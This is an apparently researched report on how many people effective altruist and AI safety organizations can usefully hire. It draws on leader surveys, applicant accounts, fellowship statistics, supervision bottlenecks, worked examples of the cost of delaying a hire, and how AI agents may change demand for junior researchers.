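On these averages, hiring the runner-up would give an organization about two-thirds of what it gains from its first choice. Someone who turns down a junior job therefore costs the employer about $89,000 rather than $272,000. Rethink Priorities didn't specify a period, but if the person would have stayed for three years, this is just under $30,000 a year. 80,000 Hours happens to use the same sum in the question it suggests job-seekers ask charities. Someone who could donate more than that might do better to let the runner-up have the job, especially if another charity needs the money more. But taking the job frees the runner-up for other work, and if that work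 is also useful, the $89,000 understates what the first choice contributes.

The answers varied widely, and a few large ones raised the averages. The median gap between first and second choice was $50,000 for junior posts and $225,000 for senior ones. Rethink Priorities also compared the value each leader put on filling a post with the gap that leader gave. The median ratio was 5 for junior posts and 4 for senior ones, which would make the gap about a fifth of the value of filling a junior post and a quarter for a senior one.

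The survey was also very small. Judging by the averages, only 18 or 19 people answered these questions. They had half an hour for the whole survey, and two of the guests later wrote that they had felt rushed. Rethink Priorities and CEA emailed about a hundred other organizations, but only seven responded.

The 2024 valuations are far lower than those of 2018, but the questions differed, so the drop doesn't show that hires had become less valuable. In 2018 leaders imagined losing a trained employee for three years, during which nobody else could employ that person, and they were not to allow for a replacement. When Rethink Priorities asked what it would be worth to the whole movement to gain someone with the lifetime impact of a typical hire, the average answers were again above $2 million for a junior hire and $7 million for a senior one.

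One commenter on *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* doubted that the first choice is ahead by as much as a third. A leader who took that gap literally should be about as happy with the first choice working two-thirds of the hours at full pay as with the runner-up working full-time. The commenter also questioned whether employers can identify their best applicant. Even the SAT, an American college admissions test refined over many years, can't reliably pick out the best reader in a large group of good students, and a hiring process has fewer questions and more subjective marking. If another set of work tests would have produced a different winner, the winner is probably not far ahead. But the person who brought up the survey had already pointed out that leaders were comparing two finalists after a thorough selection process. With a quick search, they might have hired their tenth choice, who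 could be much worse.

Nobody seems to have published a newer leader survey of this kind. The forum met again in 2025, and EA Forum lists several memos written for it, but no survey of leaders after 2024.

### Applicants' accounts

Applicants gave a very different impression. In 2019 someone using the name "EA applicant" wrote that they had applied for 20 jobs at effective altruist organizations in a year and got none, and that friends with similar backgrounds had also failed. The writer had understood the movement's message to be that "we really, really need people working on these things". By early 2020 the post had the most votes of any on the EA Forum.

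Some employers confirmed that they had plenty of good applicants. Peter Hurford, a co-founder of Rethink Charity, wrote in response to the 2019 survey that his organizations were turning down really strong applicants for senior roles, people they would otherwise have loved to hire. Applications to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start charities, rose from 140 to about 2,000 in a year, for 15 to 20 places.

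*Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* describes about 25 job applications its author made in the first half of 2025. Most of the jobs attracted 300 to 400 candidates, and one, at Open Philanthropy, attracted more than 1,200. If a junior post has 300 applicants, an average candidate's chance of adding that $89,000 is worth about $300, before counting the hours spent on forms and work tests.

But the number of applications is a poor guide to how many people could do the job. One experienced employer replied that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications must have been nonsense or very low-effort. An 80,000 Hours staff member who had run five hiring rounds there received between 91 and 137 applications each time. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which draws on a survey of 91 employers, found that the organization's job board was sending them more weak candidates in 2025 than in 2024. Yet among the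 45 employers who gave usable answers, the board also supplied about a fifth of the top candidates.

Animal Advocacy Careers, which advertises jobs at animal charities, had better evidence of a shortage, based on what employers did rather than what they said. Its representative reported in the same discussion that it had published about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024. Employers had to readvertise 18 percent of the roughly 380 "high impact" jobs, compared with 2.5 percent of the rest. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the "high impact" group included only jobs that called for scarce skills. The job-seeker knew of two other people who had at least one of those skills, had worked at effective altruist organizations, and were still looking for work.

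Both accounts can be true. An employer may reject hundreds of people because most are unsuitable, or because it can't tell which ones are suitable. It may also prefer leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. Coefficient Giving's *Our approach to recruiting a strong team* accepts that the organization will sometimes lose a candidate who can't wait, because it prefers not to hire without good information.

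### The next person hired

Measuring how much room an organization has would require knowing what the next hire would add, minus the time and money spent taking that person in. Leaders instead put prices on people they already had, or on the candidates for a single post. Applicants can report how many others wanted the job, but they don't see how much of a manager's week a newcomer would take.

The 2024 survey gives a rough answer for junior staff. The median leader valued the second-choice applicant at $95,000 more than an empty post. Rethink Priorities pointed out that this may be about what a hire costs once taxes, administration and managers' time are included, so hiring the runner-up may often not be worthwhile. That depends on whether leaders had already subtracted those costs, which the survey left up to them. The $95,000 is also for a runner-up who fills the vacancy. A runner-up hired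 in addition to the first choice would presumably be worth less, because they would do less urgent work and compete for the same manager's attention.

In *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo for the 2025 forum, Friedrich (2025) proposes that employers share the names of strong finalists with one another. A second employer would then save some of the work of selection, but would still have to train and supervise anyone it hired.

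In 2018, 80,000 Hours wanted to know how urgently organizations needed people, so it asked leaders to choose between their last good hire and two equally good people who would arrive some years later. The median leader would have waited two years. But a few said they placed little value on the second person, because they didn't need two people with the same skills. 80,000 Hours had not meant the question that way, but these leaders' answers are among the few in any of these surveys about what one more employee would add.

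## Judging how many people AI safety organizations can take

In 2015, donors who cared about AI safety had trouble finding researchers to fund. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it judged enough to cover the remaining good proposals. According to Todd's article for 80,000 Hours, other large funders, some of them billionaires, also wanted to pay for safety researchers but didn't think there were enough good ones.

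By 2026 plenty of people wanted to work in AI safety, but most were beginners. About twenty fellowships were on course to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. In these programs, newcomers spend a few months on AI safety research under a mentor. Many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600 applicants, or about 0.5 percent, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, is easier to get into. Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) lists 2,203 applications and 126 offers for its summer program, a rate of 5.7 percent.

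Fellowships do lead to jobs. Anthropic hired more than 40 percent of its first fellowship cohort full-time. By MATS's own count, about 80 percent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety, though less prestigious programs may do worse. But permanent posts grow slowly. The Institute for Law & AI received 9.5 times as many applications for its research fellowship in 2025 as in 2024, while its core staff grew from 20 to 28, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

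### What employers look for

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for people who can set their own direction and need little help. They also feel they can't risk a bad hire, so they give most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a recommendation from a trusted colleague. GiveWell described its own hiring similarly twelve years earlier.

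MATS summarized its impressions without giving counts, and one person conducted all the interviews. Most interviews were about technical research, so the findings on policy jobs rest on only a few conversations. MATS also depends on donors who pay for training, although a shortage of places for juniors gives them little reason to fund more of it. In BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, hiring managers also wanted people who could lead work independently from the start. BlueDot runs introductory courses on AI safety and recommends one of them to anyone who wants to become able to do this.

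The 38 leaders who answered a 2025 survey were more encouraging. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, several of them thought one to three years of relevant experience, plus a course or fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research. They had trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. 80,000 Hours published these results in a newsletter without saying how many leaders gave each answer.

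Other reports from the field add research managers, heads of operations and grantmakers to the list. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety. Even small shortages in these roles matter, because one missing head of operations may prevent an organization from hiring several researchers, and one missing grantmaker may leave a whole project without money.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight organizations on June 17, 2026. About four (6 percent) were open to people early in their careers, while about 32 (46 percent) had a senior title such as director or chief of staff.

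The 6 percent may be too low, because a job counted as open to beginners only if its title included a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or if the description asked for two years' experience or less. Only 11 of the 69 descriptions gave a number of years, and most of the jobs without a senior title didn't indicate their level. On the other hand, employers fill many senior posts through their networks without advertising, so AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that the true picture is, if anything, worse for beginners. A count of vacancies also doesn't measure how many people an organization can absorb, since a new director may create places for juniors.

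### Too few supervisors or too much caution

Some people who have tried to enter the field think its organizations have room for more people than they hire. In 2026, 18 professionals who were trying to move into AI safety, with an average of 15 years of work experience, and 7 people on the hiring side described the process in interviews. One professional had gone through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totaling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. One employer received 670 applications for a single post. Another said that at least 20 candidates in each round looked ready to move forward immediately. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some employers said they preferred this to hiring the wrong person.

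Most of the career changers came forward after an article about the field's hiring problems, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. But the MATS figures offer some support for their view. Of the 189 summer program applicants whom at least one mentor ranked, 63 ended up on the waiting list, one for every two who got an offer.

Employers reply that promising candidates often disappoint. Some applicants could not discuss the experience on their own résumés, and one organization found that people with impressive backgrounds in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. Critics point to technology companies that make an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement. But one commenter in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* noted that Google had almost 50,000 employees in 2013, and said a company that large can take risks on individual hires that a small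 nonprofit can't. Another argued that if a charity hires too many people, it will spend more than it gains in impact.

Critics reply that an empty post does harm, just as a bad hire does, but employers seem to worry much more about the bad hire. One commenter in the same thread, drawing on conversations with people in mid-career, said that candidates with a couple of years in effective altruist jobs can be chosen over people who have held much more responsible positions elsewhere. If so, posts take longer to fill partly because employers are looking for the wrong kind of experience.

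Whether a longer search is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the chance of a bad hire. Suppose a filled post is worth $15,000 a month more than it costs, and six more months of searching would reduce that chance from 30 percent to 15 percent. The delay costs $90,000, so it is worthwhile only if a bad hire would do more than $600,000 of damage. If two more months would reduce the chance by the same amount, the threshold falls to $200,000. A bad director might well do $200,000 of damage, but a junior analyst probably wouldn't.

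Delay costs more when the vacancy is for a supervisor. If filling the post would also make room for two juniors, each worth $5,000 a month more than they cost, six months of delay costs $150,000 and the threshold rises to $1 million. The candidate who waited eight months was applying to manage people. An organization that takes eight months to choose a manager may therefore be causing the shortage of supervision that it gives as its reason for not hiring.

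Management experience alone may not be enough, because people in the field disagree about how quickly a newcomer can learn what they need to know about AI safety. Some think a competent professional needs only weeks, while others doubt it. Operations is more promising for faster hiring, because much of the work, such as finance and legal matters, requires little knowledge of AI.

The evidence is stronger that a lack of supervision limits the hiring of junior researchers, since employers have described this problem in several separate accounts. Caution probably explains more of the vacancies in management and operations. Some room is certainly also going unused because of internal rules on headcount. MATS heard that these rules kept some large organizations from growing when they clearly had the capacity.

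### Questions about a single organization

A donor or job-seeker usually wants to know about one employer, and the average for the field is a poor guide. These six questions should give a rough idea of its room:

1. How many hours a week could its senior staff give a newcomer, and what would they stop doing?
2. How senior are its openings? Several vacancies for managers suggest that it has little room for juniors now but may have more once it fills them.
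3. How long do its posts stay open, and how long does it take to decide on a candidate?
4. For how many years has it secured the money for salaries?
5. Who runs its operations, and could that person cope with a larger staff?
6. What became of the juniors it took on in the last two years? If several now supervise others, it can probably take more.

Job advertisements can help answer some of these questions. In March, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI models pose a serious threat, advertised for an engineer with at least eight years' experience of cloud infrastructure. It offered between about $286,000 and $429,000 a year and was still advertising in June. At that salary, a lack of money probably doesn't explain why the job was still open. METR also advertised that spring for someone to manage about five operations staff (*Director of Operations*). A recent graduate could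 reasonably conclude that METR needed experienced people first.

GovAI researches AI policy and trains people to work on it. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its research team grew from 11 to 17 people in 2025. It also set up two new teams and promoted someone to research manager, so its capacity to supervise was growing too. John Halstead, a former Research Scholar at GovAI, now leads one of the teams. GovAI has thus turned at least one of its trainees into a supervisor, which is the slow way of adding room that GiveWell's experience would suggest.

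GovAI also hosted a record 74 fellows for three months each, equivalent to 18 or 19 people working all year, which is more than its whole research team. It took on 11 new Research Scholars. Unless outside mentors did much of the supervision, its own researchers can't have had much time to spare.

GovAI's openings include a three-month fellowship in Washington in the summer of 2027 and a post for someone who wants to found a new organization. It aims to fill the founder's post within six weeks of the first conversation with a candidate. In 2025 it offered three former scholars longer-term jobs. Others from its programs went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

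GovAI therefore seems to have room for dozens of temporary newcomers a year but only a handful of permanent researchers, including some whose work it has already seen. A fellow will probably have to find a job elsewhere. A donor would still need to know how long GovAI's money will last and whether it has found senior people for the larger office it plans in Washington. Without those senior people, more money probably wouldn't create many more permanent posts.

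### Making more room

Research managers are the most direct remedy. They keep projects on schedule, help people who are stuck and advise them on what to do next, so the senior researcher can focus on judging the research. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, a senior research manager there starts by leading three or four research managers, a team that supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. Some researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent extreme suffering in the future, have no line manager. CLR's *Open Position* advertises for a research manager to be their main source of regular support.

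In the earlier supervision example, cutting supervision from six hours a week per junior to four gave each senior researcher room for a third junior. A research manager who made this possible for six seniors would add at least six places. But good managers are hard to find. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, expected a lack of management capacity to limit its growth. A comment on *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* quotes the team as saying it had found the manager role challenging to fill.

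New organizations can also add places. GovAI offers its founders a year to work out what to build, with $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. MATS (2026) has added a track for founders and people who want to build up the field, and now runs three fellowships a year. However, a new organization adds little room if its founder was already supervising people elsewhere, because the old employer loses places as the new one gains them. The founders who add the most room are people who can supervise but aren't yet supervising anyone.

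Longer trials might help employers choose, but they take up scarce supervision time. Some employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship is too short to show whether someone can work independently or only does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials because they thought they could then assess four or five times as many people. Only three such trials fit into twelve weeks, so reaching that number would also require taking more people at once and giving each less attention. METR's *Careers* describes a shorter option, a paid in-person trial that typically lasts about two days.

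Another suggestion is for mentors to rate their fellows on judgment, speed, communication and independence at the end of a fellowship, all using the same form. This would take almost no extra work, because mentors have already spent months learning these things about their fellows. One employer complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant", so mentors would have to be frank for the ratings to be useful.

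### When AI agents do junior work

AI agents can now do much of the work that organizations used to give junior researchers. In March 2026, David Africa predicted in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that within six to twelve months AI would do nearly all well-specified technical work in the field, such as running an experiment with fixed settings or implementing a method from a paper. Africa advised against hiring people mainly for this work, and expected that deciding which questions matter and turning a vague worry into a precise question would take longer to automate, so experienced people with good judgment would become more valuable.

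The employers MATS interviewed a few months earlier had similar expectations. They still wanted people who could run experiments quickly, but expected to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years. They also found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. The same pattern may be appearing elsewhere. Researchers at King's College London found that companies exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5 percent on average and junior jobs by 5.8 percent, according to ITPro's *Are we facing an AI-fueled talent pipeline time bomb?*.

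In the supervision example, the first junior produced 25 useful hours a week but took away 18. If an agent could have done 10 of those 25 hours just as well, the junior adds only 15, and the senior is better off with no juniors at all. The agent's work also needs checking, which leaves the senior with even less time.

But juniors can use agents too. If a junior with agents produces 50 useful hours a week, and the senior has to spend 12 hours checking that work instead of 6, all the gains and losses in the example double, so each senior still has room for two juniors. If the checking takes only 8 hours, the third junior becomes worthwhile, with a net gain of 10 hours. The effect on an organization's room depends on whether agents increase a junior's output faster than the time needed to check it, and the interviews suggest that in 2025 they often didn't.

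An employer that stops hiring juniors saves senior time immediately, but in a few years it will have nobody to promote, which is a serious problem if it still needs human supervisors. Africa expected AI to remain a poor substitute for experienced judgment until at least the autumn of 2027, and most juniors hired today would need longer than that to learn to supervise. Training them is therefore worthwhile only if human judgment stays valuable for several years after that, or if they do enough useful work in the meantime to make up for the senior time they take.
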